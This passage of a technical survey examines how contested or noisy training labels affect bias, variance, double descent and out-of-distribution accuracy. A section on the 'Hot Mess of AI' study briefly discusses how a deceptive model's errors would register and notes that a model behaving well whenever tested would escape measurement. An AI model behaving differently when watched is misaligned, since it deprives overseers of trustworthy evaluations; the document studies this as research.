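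Jamison and Gurevych (2015) found a similar result in earlier work with simpler models, without a shift in the data. In *Noise or additional information?*, they removed the training items with the lowest agreement from five language tasks in which several crowdworkers had labelled each item. This improved results significantly on four tasks, though for detecting political bias the gain appeared only on contested test items. F1 rose from 0.513 to 0.543 for recognising whether one sentence entails another, and from 0.790 to 0.810 for tagging parts of speech in tweets. Filtering did not help on the fifth task, checking whether a word's ending had been removed correctly, which Jamison and Gurevych attribute to having too few agreement levels to filter finely.

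A stricter cutoff lowered the entailment score to 0.499 and the tagging score to 0.771, both below the scores without filtering. This is a simple case of the variance trade-off, since each deletion removes some label noise but also some data, and after a point the harm from losing data outweighs the benefit of removing noise. That point comes early when there are few examples. On the smallest dataset, 100 headlines rated for sadness, the correlation with human ratings was 0.446 without filtering, 0.453 with a mild filter and 0.326 with a strict one.

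Jamison and Gurevych found the largest gains on contested test items. On the headlines, the correlation for contested items rose from 0.115 to 0.265. This is a reason not to assume that a model needs contested training examples to handle contested inputs. However, there were only 20 contested headlines, and where several cutoffs were possible, the researchers chose the one that worked best on contested items in a development set. Leonardelli and colleagues' results are less clear. On 3–2 test tweets, training on 900 contested tweets did slightly better than training on 900 unanimous ones (0.567 against 0.552), and training on the larger set of 5–0 and 4–1 tweets did slightly better than either (0.574).

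### Easy or hard examples, depending on how much data there is

The results so far seem to conflict, because training on difficult examples helps when they are the ones a model wavers over and hurts when they are the ones annotators disagree on. Label quality explains much of the difference. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) presents a theory of what to expect when every label is correct.

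Sorscher and colleagues use inputs x that are lists of N random numbers. A "teacher", a fixed list of weights T, labels each input by the sign of T·x, the weighted sum of its entries. A "student" has to recover the teacher's rule from P labelled examples, or α = P/N examples per weight. A briefly trained student with weights J gives each example a margin, y(J·x), where y is the label (+1 or −1). A large margin means the example is easy, and a margin near zero means it lies close to the student's boundary. A new student is then trained on a fraction f of the examples, chosen by margin.

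When examples are chosen at random, test error falls in proportion to 1/α. Choosing by margin changes this, and the best choice depends on how much data there was at the start. Keeping the hardest examples, those nearest the boundary, is much better than keeping random ones when data are plentiful, but worse when data are scarce. With scarce data, keeping the easiest examples is best. An example near the boundary is almost at right angles to T, so it gives little information about T's rough direction, which a student with few examples still has to learn. Once the student has learned that direction, easy examples add no information, and only those near the boundary can refine it.

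The gain from selecting hard examples also fades if the fraction kept is fixed. The error first drops exponentially as data grow, then settles back to the 1/α rate. Keeping the faster rate requires discarding a larger share as the starting dataset grows. Sorscher and colleagues also found the switch from easy to hard examples in a real network, the image classifier ResNet-18, which they trained on subsets of CIFAR-10. They suggest that earlier studies recommended hard examples without qualification because those studies started from large datasets.

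The failure on WinoGrande only loosely resembles the scarce-data case. The theory depends on the size of the original dataset, which stayed at 40,000, and it predicts a higher error, not a model that learns nothing.

More important for ambiguous data, the teacher labels examples just beside the boundary as reliably as any others. With human labels, the examples near the boundary are often the ones people disagree on, so the hardest examples also have the noisiest labels. The theory's advice to keep hard examples therefore applies to examples that a model wavers over but whose labels are sound, and it doesn't cover examples that people dispute. The theory also assumes that test inputs come from the same source as the training inputs.

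Artificial datasets give a cleaner check, because a program generates the labels, with no annotators to disagree. *Harnessing Dataset Cartography for Improved Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (İnce, Zeraati and colleagues, 2023) used two such datasets. In COGS the model translates a sentence such as "A frog hopped" into a logical formula, and in CFQ it translates questions about films and people into database queries. The test sentences combine familiar parts in new ways, which makes them OOD. İnce and colleagues trained small transformers without pretraining. Because the outputs are sequences, they tried three ways of measuring confidence. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, with the range across the three confidence measures.

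| Training data | CFQ | COGS |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-to-learn third | 9.9 to 12.4 | 0.0 to 0.1 |
| Wavering third | 17.7 to 23.5 | 3.3 to 26.7 |
| Hard-to-learn third | 34.7 to 36.6 | 45.4 to 53.5 |
| Random third | 34.0 | 18.7 |
| Full set | 38.7 | 42.5 |

The advantage of wavering examples did not carry over. On CFQ, training on them gave far worse results than training on random examples by every measure, and on COGS the result depended on how İnce and colleagues measured confidence. The hard-to-learn third gave the best results and on COGS beat the full set, which fits the idea that difficult examples are valuable when their labels are correct. Choosing wavering examples therefore does not help in every setting. This experiment differed from the original in having no pretraining, a different kind of output and a different kind of shift, and İnce and colleagues do not isolate which of these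 matters.

Training on hard-to-learn examples can work badly where labels are less clean. Bishnu and Gondoputro (2022), in *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps*, repeated the SNLI experiment with a smaller model, DistilRoBERTa. Training on the third the model wavered over gave 88.9% on SNLI's test set, against 87.9% for a random third and 89.8% for the full set. They call the test set out-of-distribution, but it comes from SNLI itself, so the study supports the original result only on familiar data. The hard-to-learn third gave 58.6%, and they suspect that mislabelled pairs were part of the cause. Swayamdipta and colleagues had reached 91.8% on the same test set by training RoBERTa-large on its own hard-to-learn third. Label errors alone probably can't produce a gap of 33 points, since the 15,000 pairs flagged as wrong in SNLI would fill at most 8%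 of such a subset. The choice of model seems to matter at least as much, and a map made with one model may be a poor guide for choosing another's training examples.

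## Bias and variance in networks large enough to fit every label

Most of the calculations so far describe models with fewer weights than training examples. Such a model can't match every label, so it averages over them, which reduces the influence of any single contested label. A large neural network can fit every training label exactly (interpolation), even when the dataset happened to record the minority vote for a contested example. These networks often predict new data better than smaller ones, although the classical account implies that they should have very high variance.

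The evidence here applies only indirectly to contested examples. In most of the experiments, researchers replaced some labels in a fairly clean dataset with random ones. This resembles labelling a contested example with one person's answer, because in both cases the label depends partly on chance. But random replacement is equally likely to affect any image and can produce absurd labels, whereas people disagree about particular images and mostly choose between plausible answers.

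### Error peaks where a model only just fits

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, trained models of different sizes on 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each model computes N random features of an image and predicts with a weighted sum of them, choosing the weights by least squares. As N grew, test error fell and then rose, as the classical trade-off predicts. At N = 10,000, the model could first fit every training label exactly, but it was useless for recognising new digits. With still more features, test error fell below its earlier minimum. This curve is called double descent, and the size at which a model first fits all its labels is the interpolation threshold.

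Extra features can help a model that already fits its training data perfectly because they make smaller and smoother solutions available. Beyond the threshold, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data, and Belkin and colleagues' procedure picks the set with the smallest sum of squares. In a one-dimensional illustration with ten data points, the size of the fitted weights (on a suitable scale) was 695 with 40 features and 159 with 4,000. Both curves pass through all ten points, but the curve with 4,000 features swings much less between them.

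The least-squares formula from earlier gives the same shape. Suppose there are n training examples and p features, each an independent standard normal variable. When p is below n − 1, the trace in that formula averages p/(n − p − 1). *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) gives a matching expression for the smallest-weights fit with more features than examples, which averages n/(p − n − 1) for these features. Multiplying either average by the variance of a recorded vote gives the part of the prediction variance that comes from the labels. The table shows this part for 100 examples, each with one vote.

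| Features | Every example splits people 90–10 | Every example splits people 60–40 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 2.40 |
| 98 | 8.8 | 23.5 |
| 102 | 9.0 | 24.0 |
| 110 | 1.00 | 2.67 |
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.027 |

Near 100 features, the data barely vary along some direction, so the model needs huge weights in that direction to match the last few labels. With 1,000 features, the noise spreads over many directions and has little effect in any of them. More disagreement multiplies the whole curve by about 2.7 here, so it adds far more error at the peak than elsewhere. Using the mean of five votes as each label, instead of a single vote, would divide every entry by five.

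The table leaves out bias, which is large in this example. With 1,000 equally important features and 100 examples, the fit with the smallest weights predicts only a tenth of the correct value on average. Large models generalise well when a few features matter a lot and the fit spreads the noise across many minor ones.

The threshold for a neural network also depends on the number of classes. Belkin and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on 4,000 digits in ten classes, and its error peaked at about 40,000 weights (roughly 50 hidden units), which is the number of examples times the number of classes. By the same rule, a network would need about a billion weights to fit ImageNet, which has a million photographs in a thousand classes, so a network with millions of weights may still be below the threshold. Many networks used on ImageNet at the time were smaller than a billion weights,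 and Belkin and colleagues thought the classical curve described them better.

### How label noise enlarges the peak

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found the same curve in image classifiers and translation models. In their noise experiments, they gave a chosen share of training images random wrong labels, fixed before training began, and then trained networks of increasing width. They defined a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no error. Test error tends to peak where this number is close to the size of the training set.

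Label noise raises the peak in test error and moves it to larger networks, because labels that follow no pattern are harder to fit. The table shows the network width at which test error peaked in three of Nakkiran and colleagues' settings and one from *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023).

| Images and network | Labels as supplied | With random wrong labels added |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Plateau, no peak | Peak at 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% noise |
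| CIFAR-10, five-layer network | No peak | Peak at 10% and 20% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | Peak | Peak at 10% and 20% |
| 4,000 MNIST digits, two-layer network | Error falls steadily | Peak at 10% and 20% |

The peak grows with the share of wrong labels, as *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) also notes. Without added noise, though, the results depend on details of training. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports a peak for five-layer networks on unaltered CIFAR-10 labels, and higher peaks at 10% and 20% noise.

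Error can also peak during a single training run, as a network passes from not fitting its labels to fitting them. In *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021), ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 showed a strong peak, averaged over ten random seeds, when more than 2.5% of the labels were noisy, both at the standard width and in a wider version. Below 2.5% the peak did not occur at any width, and the narrower networks showed little of it at any noise level.

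Nakkiran and colleagues think the underlying cause of the peak in error on CIFAR-100 is a mismatch between what the network can represent easily and what the labels require. They caution against explaining the peak by disagreement over labels, even though CIFAR-100 has more ambiguous images than CIFAR-10. Suppose a fixed but very complicated rule changed the labels. An ideal predictor could learn the rule, so there would be no irreducible noise. They would still expect the network's error to peak just as it does with random labels, so a peak is not evidence that people disagree.

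More training data can worsen results near the threshold. For some sizes of translation model, Nakkiran and colleagues got worse results from 18,000 training sentences than from 4,000, because the larger set moved the peak in test error to those sizes. Adding contested examples with single-vote labels could plausibly do the same, since those labels are hard to fit, but none of these experiments tests this.

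Double descent may matter little in practice. It often disappears if training stops at the best moment, though Nakkiran and colleagues found one exception, ResNets trained on unaltered CIFAR-100 labels. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) cites this disappearance as a reason practitioners seldom meet double descent, and adds that counting parameters may be a poor way to measure a network's complexity. Two other papers support that point with measures by which the largest models are simpler than those at the peak. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) produces the same curve with a linear model and tracks it with effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in weight space that the data determine, which rises up to the threshold and then falls. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) estimates how many parameters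 a network effectively uses on CIFAR-10. Past the threshold, that number keeps rising for training images but falls for test images.

### Measuring both terms as networks widen

Double descent is a pattern in total error. It is consistent with the bias-variance identity, which holds for any model, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes it largely to variance. Confirming this requires measuring bias and variance separately.

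*A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) reports that bias and variance both fall as networks widen, which contradicts Geman and colleagues' expectation that low bias comes with high variance. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, found a more detailed pattern. They split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 into two halves and trained a copy of a ResNet34 on each. They estimated the variance for each test image as half the squared distance between the two copies' predictions. They repeated this with three random splits at each width and subtracted the variance from the total error to get the bias.

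As width grew from an eighth of the standard to four times it, bias fell steadily, while variance rose and then fell. Yang and colleagues point out that the figures in the 2018 paper show the same rise and fall in variance, though it is not mentioned in the text. The pattern in bias and variance also held for other network designs, for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-100, and for cross-entropy loss.

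The shape of the total error curve depends on whether bias or variance is larger. On unaltered CIFAR-10 labels the bias was much larger, so total error fell steadily despite the hump in the variance. When Yang and colleagues replaced some training labels with random classes, the variance rose enough that total error fell, rose and fell again. This explains why researchers often have to add label noise to see double descent.

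Bias here is the error left after subtracting the variance, measured against the recorded hard label, so it includes irreducible label noise, which matters for contested examples. The result that bias dominates therefore means that bias and label noise together dominate, though the difference is probably small on CIFAR-10, where people agree about most images.

A model's predictions can have variance even when the labels contain no noise and the training data is unlimited. Yang and colleagues analysed this case in a linear network with a random, fixed first layer. If the network has γ times as many hidden units as input dimensions, with γ at most 1, the first layer preserves a random fraction γ of the input's directions. With almost no regularisation and the size of the signal set to 1, the average prediction is γ times the correct one, which gives a squared bias of (1 − γ)², and the variance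 is γ(1 − γ). The variance comes entirely from the random first layer and peaks when there are half as many hidden units as input dimensions.

Yang and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR10-C, which adds 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and simulated weather, to the test images. Bias and variance both increased, but most of the extra error was bias. This is closer to what happens in misspecified least squares, where a model trained on one region is consistently wrong in another, than in the well-specified case, where unfamiliar data mainly amplify variance. These networks were trained on ordinary labels, however, so the experiment does not show how corruption affects a network that has fitted many wrong ones.

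### Which part of the variance disagreement feeds

A network's prediction depends on random draws of the training inputs, the labels recorded for them, and the initial weights. The 2018 paper separates the variance due to sampling the data from the variance due to optimisation, mainly the initial weights. In sufficiently large networks, the variance due to sampling hardly changed with width, while the variance due to optimisation shrank as width grew. Yang and colleagues do not separate the two, so the fall in variance they measured may come mostly from the initial weights.

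Adlam and Pennington (2020) split the variance into parts due to the data, the initial weights and label noise, as Nikolaou summarises their work. According to *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024), this finer split helps explain double descent in deep networks.

Annotators' disagreement adds to the label-noise part of the variance, but it can also interact with the other random draws, such as the initial weights. Suppose a test question lies close to one training example on which people split evenly. The dataset records a single vote, so the example's label is 1 or 0 with equal probability, while the correct prediction for the test question is 0.5. Depending on the initial weights, half of all networks copy the label and the other half predict 0.5 from a wider group of examples.

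Over fresh votes and fresh initial weights, the variance of the prediction is 0.125. It divides as follows:

- If we average over initial weights, the prediction is 0.75 when the label is 1 and 0.25 when it is 0. The variance due to the label alone is 0.0625.
- If we average over labels, every setting of the initial weights gives 0.5, so the initial weights contribute nothing on their own.
- The other 0.0625 is an interaction, because the initial weights matter only once the dataset has recorded a particular vote.

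Suppose a researcher keeps the dataset, with its recorded label of 1, and changes only the random seed. Half the networks predict 1 and half predict 0.5. Their average is 0.75, so the measured variance and the squared bias are both 0.0625. Half of the error caused by the chance outcome of a single vote therefore looks like bias. Averaging over more seeds can't remove this apparent bias, but collecting more votes can reduce it. If the dataset recorded the mean of five votes, the total variance would fall from 0.125 to 0.025.

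### When fitted noise does little harm

Networks that fit every label have zero training error, but their error on new data varies greatly. Mallinar and colleagues (2022) classify them by how this error changes as the training set grows. Overfitting is *benign* if the error approaches the lowest achievable level, *tempered* if it settles at a fixed amount above that level, and *catastrophic* if the model fails altogether.

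Nikolaou illustrates the first two with an artificial task. The label depends on one informative feature with eight values, and the input also includes 16 irrelevant yes-or-no features. Random noise flips 20% of the labels for half of the values and 10% for the rest, so even the best possible predictor is wrong 15% of the time. Five methods, none of them a neural network, fitted almost every label in a training set of 4,096 examples.

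| Method | Error above the 15% minimum, in points |
|---|---|
| Memorise-and-smooth | 0.1 |
| Random forest | 0.5 |
| Gradient boosting | 6.4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 12.5 |
| Single decision tree | 13.1 |

Memorise-and-smooth, which Nikolaou constructed, returns the stored label for any input in its training set. For any other input, it returns the majority label among training examples with the same informative value. Since new inputs almost never match a stored one exactly, the wrong labels almost never affect a prediction. The nearest-neighbour rule stores the same labels but predicts the label of the closest training example, so each prediction is subject to the noise in that one label.

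Nikolaou proves that all methods that fit every label retain the same amount of information about the label noise. In this task, that is about 2,437 bits, or 0.595 bits for each of the 4,096 examples. Good methods differ from bad ones in how much of this information affects their predictions on new inputs. Nikolaou measures this with *expressed information*, the entropy of the prediction at a given input across repeated training runs on fresh samples. Expressed information is 0.007 bits for memorise-and-smooth and 0.642 bits for nearest neighbour.

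Fitted noise does little harm when a prediction depends on many labels at once, or when the noise lies in directions that rarely matter for new inputs. Bartlett and colleagues found that benign overfitting in linear models occurs under conditions of the second kind. Fitted noise does harm near the interpolation threshold, where the model has no spare directions to absorb it, and in methods that copy a single label for each prediction. These claims hold only for new inputs from the same source as the training data, because a direction that rarely matters there may matter a lot elsewhere.

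"Benign" here refers to accuracy. A model can reach the lowest possible error rate by giving the more popular answer to every disputed question, yet assign each of those answers a probability near 1. Its probabilities would then be badly biased relative to the vote shares.

### Why accuracy behaves differently from squared error

Variance always adds to squared error. Domingos showed in 2000 that its effect on accuracy depends on whether the model is usually right. He defined the *main prediction* at an input as the answer that training runs give most often. Bias is whether the main prediction is wrong, and variance is the probability that a run gives a different answer.

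With two possible answers the calculation is short. Let η be the share of people who give the more popular answer, and a the probability that a training run gives it. The run is wrong with probability

a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η = (1 − η) + (1 − a)(2η − 1).

The first term is irreducible noise and the second is the excess error. If the main prediction is the popular answer, a model departs from it with probability 1 − a, so variance adds to the error. If the main prediction is the unpopular answer, a model departs from it with probability a, so more variance reduces the error.

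Suppose that 80% of people label an example yes. If 90% of training runs predict yes, the excess error is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, and it rises to 0.24 if only 60% do. But if 90% of runs predict no, the excess error is 0.54, and it falls to 0.36 if the runs are less consistent and only 60% predict no.

Combining several models by majority vote reduces variance, so it helps in one case and hurts in the other. For example, each run might depart from the main prediction 40% of the time on a question that everyone answers the same way.

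| Models that vote | Error if the main prediction is right | Error if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 32% | 68% |
| 25 | 15% | 85% |

This makes accuracy on out-of-distribution data harder to interpret. The average model is probably wrong on a larger share of inputs there, as the CIFAR10-C results suggest, and noisier training could raise accuracy on those inputs.

The factor 2η − 1 also changes which contested examples matter. Suppose a model copies the single recorded vote of a very similar training example and is tested against one more person's vote.

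| How people split | Extra error rate from copying one vote | Extra squared error from copying one vote |
|---|---|---|
| 90–10 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 75–25 | 0.125 | 0.19 |
| 60–40 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 50–50 | 0 | 0.25 |

Copying a single vote increases squared error most when people split evenly. It doesn't reduce accuracy there, because both answers do equally well. The loss in accuracy is greatest at a 75–25 split, where the majority is clear enough to matter but a single vote still differs from it a quarter of the time.

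### Disagreement between two trained copies

Variance under accuracy has a convenient measure. Train two copies of a model independently and count how often they give different answers to the same input. If a run gives answer k with probability q(k), both copies give answer k with probability q(k)², so

probability of disagreement = 1 − Σ q(k)².

In 1996, Kohavi and Wolpert defined a classifier's variance as ½(1 − Σ q(k)²), where q(k) is the probability that a trained copy predicts class k. The disagreement between two copies is exactly twice this variance, and Nikolaou uses this identity to connect two largely separate lines of research. Yang and colleagues similarly estimate variance for squared error as half the squared distance between two copies. Neither measure needs labels for the test inputs, which is useful when the correct answers are unknown or contested.

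Disagreement between copies of a model can't reveal bias, since two copies that make the same mistake agree. The amount of disagreement also depends on what differs between the copies. The nearest-neighbour rule has no random seed, so two copies trained on the same data never disagree, but copies trained on separate samples from Nikolaou's artificial task disagree 30% of the time. Comparing seeds on one dataset would miss all of this method's variance, including the variance due to disputed labels.

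Jiang and colleagues (2022) observed that when neural networks are trained with different seeds, their disagreement rate is close to their test error. Nikolaou shows when this should fail. On the artificial task, nearest neighbour has 30% disagreement and 27% test error, and the two become equal with unlimited data. The random forest has 1.4% disagreement but 15.4% test error, because it predicts the likelier label almost every time and the remaining error is noise in the test labels. On contested data, copies of a model can therefore rarely disagree and still have a high error rate that no model could reduce.

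Nikolaou also uses expressed information to choose among methods. He trains each candidate on two separate halves of the data and prefers the one whose two copies are most consistent. On 15 real datasets with noisy labels and five seeds each, this rule's excess error relative to the best candidate was 60% lower than that of a held-out validation set. It matched five-fold cross-validation with a quarter of the computation. The rule fails when candidates are too simple to fit the task, and also when label noise is asymmetric, meaning that some classes lose more labels to errors than others. Human disagreement probably often creates asymmetric noise, because people confuse some pairs of classes far more than others.

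### Repeated answers from one language model

The largest language models cost too much to train even twice for a measurement. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, keep one trained model fixed and ask it the same question many times. They want to know whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing a wrong outcome, which they associate with bias, or by behaving inconsistently, which they associate with variance. Their main measure, *error incoherence*, is the fraction of the error that is variance. It is 0 if a model always errs in the same way and 1 if its errors cancel out on average.

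This variance differs from the variance that contested training labels cause. In the parachute example, half of all training runs give entailment a probability of 0.9 and half give it 0.3. If each model samples its answer from its probabilities, the variance of the answer over all runs is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Of this, 0.09 is variance between runs and 0.15 is the average variance within a run (0.09 for the first kind of model and 0.21 for the second). Someone who questions a single model thirty times can measure only that model's within-run variance.

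The two kinds of variance can even move in opposite directions. If a model has memorised a mistaken vote, it may repeat the mistake in every answer, so Hägele and colleagues' method would count it as bias, although another draw of the training labels would have removed it. And a model that had learned a 60–40 split perfectly, and answered accordingly, would have no variance between training runs but a variance of 0.24 between answers. (Hägele and colleagues limit the second problem by asking the frontier models for a probability for each option on multiple-choice questions.)

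The experiments used at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all current in summer 2025. The tasks included GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench (repairing real software) and questions about AI safety. Each answer used a new random seed, and each GPQA and MMLU answer also used a different set of worked examples in the prompt. For multiple-choice questions, the analysis used the cross-entropy decomposition with the correct answer as the target. It assumed no irreducible noise, which is reasonable for science questions with one right answer but would not be for contested questions.

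Their most consistent finding is that the variance share of the error rises with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it takes. Harder questions call for longer reasoning, which could explain this on its own, so they also compared longer-than-median answers with shorter answers to the same question. The longer answers had a clearly higher variance share, though accuracy was about the same.

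Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors. On easy MMLU questions, the share of error due to variance fell with size. On the hardest questions, variance shrank more slowly than bias, so its share stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. In a separate test, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate an algorithm that minimises a function step by step. As the transformers got larger, bias fell much faster than variance.

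As the theory predicts, averaging o4-mini's answers to GPQA questions reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged and left the bias unchanged. The test used 320 answers to each question, averaged in groups of up to 32. A larger reasoning budget reduced variance's share of the error only slightly, and not at all for Sonnet 4.

Critics mostly accepted the measurements but disputed the conclusion that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a forum post, objects that incoherence is a ratio and so does not measure the size of the error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost perfectly "incoherent" while hardly ever failing, and a broken model that always gives the same answer would be perfectly "coherent". The post also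 argues that incoherence stayed the same or fell with model size in most of the experiments, and that the small models' bias in the imitation test reflects a lack of ability, not a tendency to pursue a wrong goal. *the blind spot in ai safety*, published by Tech Policy Press, takes the observations seriously but denies that the conclusion for governance follows from them.

In reply to the forum post, one of the researchers agreed that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they had measured and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The researcher also conceded that some of the writing overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. Hägele and colleagues then revised their blog post to use the term "error incoherence" and to describe the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as "inconsistent". In a longer reply, a researcher defended the rest, saying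 that the link between incoherence and task length is extremely robust and that a deceptive model's errors would count as bias, because the model would consistently bring about the same unwanted outcome.

The objection about the ratio seems right, and Hägele and colleagues answer it in some of their experiments by reporting bias and variance separately. The dispute over deception is harder to settle, because their method needs a known correct answer, and a model that behaved well whenever it was tested would show neither bias nor variance.

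Another forum post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the variance itself has several causes. A model may lose track of an instruction from early in a long task, fail to look up information it needs, or have learned the wrong priorities. The post proposes repeating the instruction just before the decision to test for lost instructions, and giving the model a way to request more information to test for failures to look things up. Errors that remain after both changes would be attributed to wrong priorities. The post predicts, but does not test, that lost instructions account for most of the rise in variance on long tasks.

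## Memorised label noise when the data changes

Large networks that fit every wrong label can still do well on data like their training data, but the memorised noise may harm their performance more on data from another source. Most experiments on this question again use random wrong labels to stand in for contested examples. Several also add a spurious feature, which makes the training examples underdetermined.

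### Accuracy on the line

Models that do better in-distribution usually do better out-of-distribution too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours to large image networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on data like its training data against its accuracy on shifted data. On a probit scale, which converts an accuracy into standard deviations on a bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1), the points lie close to a straight line. The line accounts for 99.5% of the variation among 1,060 CIFAR-10 models tested on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that imitates the original, and 98.4% among 162 models tested on satellite photographs from later years.

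Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of data moved it along the line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on shifted data. If the same held for networks that memorise wrong labels, memorisation that did not reduce accuracy on familiar data would cause no additional loss on shifted data.

Miller and colleagues found exceptions, including Camelyon17, where the task is to decide whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour. The shifted test images come from a hospital absent from the training set. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. The spread remained after averaging each model's scores over ten training runs.

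### When the correlation reverses

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested whether memorised label noise can reverse the positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. They began with Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is below 5, with the digit's colour as a spurious feature. Colour was tied to the label for 35% of the digits in one part of the training data, 70% in the other part, and 10% in the OOD test data. They flipped a share of the training labels at random and trained networks of many widths until each fitted every label, including the flipped ones. With little noise, the networks that did better in-distribution also did better OOD, but with more noise they did worse OOD.

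In the second task, the networks had to classify satellite images into five kinds of site. For 90% of the training images, the region of the world was associated with particular labels. The OOD test was a standard set of images from later dates. Sanyal and colleagues added label noise at a rate of 0.5 and fine-tuned more than 400 networks, with five designs and various widths, learning rates and strengths of regularisation.

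| Training labels | Region linked to label | Every label fitted | ID and OOD accuracy across networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Yes | Yes | Negatively correlated |
| Clean | Yes | Yes | Positively correlated |
| Noisy | Yes | No | Positively correlated, but less than with clean labels |
| Noisy | No | Not reported | Almost uncorrelated |

The networks in the third row were trained with early stopping, stronger regularisation or fewer units. So in these data the reversal occurred only when label noise, memorisation and a spurious feature were all present.

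Among networks that memorised all their training data, those with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to have lower accuracy on shifted data, so choosing the network that scores best on familiar data would be a poor way to find one that does well on shifted data. This negative correlation is a narrower finding than "memorising noise lowers OOD accuracy".

The linear simulation in *Accuracy on the wrong line* gives more direct evidence of harm. Each input has 300 features, only one of which is relevant to the label, and 20% of the training labels are wrong. The model is logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. With clean labels, more training data raised accuracy on both familiar and shifted inputs. With noisy labels, it raised accuracy on familiar inputs but lowered it on shifted ones. A larger dataset contains more wrong labels, which the relevant feature can't explain, so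 the model put larger weights on more of the irrelevant features.

### What the shift has to do

The theorem behind this simulation concerns a linear classifier that has already put weight on irrelevant features. A shift then moves those features and leaves the relevant ones alone. Suppose that the model uses k irrelevant features with weights between τ and M in size, and that the shift pushes them against the signs of their weights by γ on average. Let C be the largest score that the model gives to any input it classifies as positive. If the total push exceeds C, the probability that the shift flips a positive classification is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

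Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

and σ measures how much the shift varies from input to input.

An invented example shows why the same weights do little harm on familiar data. Suppose the relevant feature gives an input a score of 1, and noise has left weights of ±0.1 on 100 irrelevant features, each with mean 0 and variance 0.1. On familiar inputs the irrelevant features mostly cancel out, and their combined contribution has a standard deviation of 0.32, which turns the score negative less than once in a thousand inputs. If each irrelevant feature shifts by 0.25 against the sign of its weight, the contributions no longer cancel. The score drops by 100 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 2.5 on average, which puts nearly every input on the wrong side. With fewer than 40 irrelevant features in use, the average drop would be smaller than the original score and the theorem would not apply.

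The effect of a shift depends heavily on its direction. If the shift moves each feature by 0.25 without regard to the weights, the pushes also mostly cancel, and the score changes by only about 0.25 either way. Across training runs with fresh wrong labels, the weights have random signs, so a fixed shift of this kind adds variance (0.06 on top of the original 0.10) but no bias. The least-squares formula describes this effect, which is modest here.

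Sanyal and colleagues gave each model its own worst-case test set. Their simulation reads the signs of the trained model's weights and shifts the irrelevant features the opposite way. They argue that a shift exactly perpendicular to the weights is unlikely and that slight misalignment is enough. However, their results give this argument weaker support. The correlation was negative when the shift was within 45 degrees of the worst direction, and it became positive as the angle approached 90 degrees. In 299 dimensions, a randomly chosen direction is usually within a few degrees of perpendicular. The simulation therefore shows that memorised noise makes a model vulnerable to some shifts, but it gives little evidence about how often an ordinary shift would be one of them.

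Spurious features are one way an ordinary shift can have this effect. If the correlation between colour and label reverses between training and testing, colour pushes every network that uses it towards the wrong label. This may be why the satellite result depended on the link between region and label.

Spurious features can also reverse the correlation without added label noise. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023), Teney, Lin and colleagues retrained the last layer of Camelyon17 networks for between 1 and 10 epochs. In most of the networks, accuracy on familiar data rose slightly during this retraining while accuracy on the new hospital fell. The team found inverse patterns on four of five further datasets, including one of paper abstracts sorted by subject. They think earlier studies missed these patterns by pooling networks with different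 starting points and by comparing too narrow a range of solutions.

### Why wrong labels favour shortcuts

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, explain how noise and spurious features interact by comparing two linear classifiers that both fit every training label. One relies on the true features and the other on a shortcut, and each uses irrelevant features to memorise the examples its rule gets wrong. Memorising requires larger weights, and ordinary training tends towards the solution with the smallest weights.

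We can compare the classifiers by counting the examples each has to memorise. Suppose there are n examples with two possible labels, the shortcut gives the true label on a share s of them, and noise flips a share η of the labels.

- The classifier with the true features must memorise the flipped labels, which number nη.
- The shortcut classifier must memorise the exceptions with clean labels, n(1 − s)(1 − η), and the ordinary examples with flipped labels, nsη.

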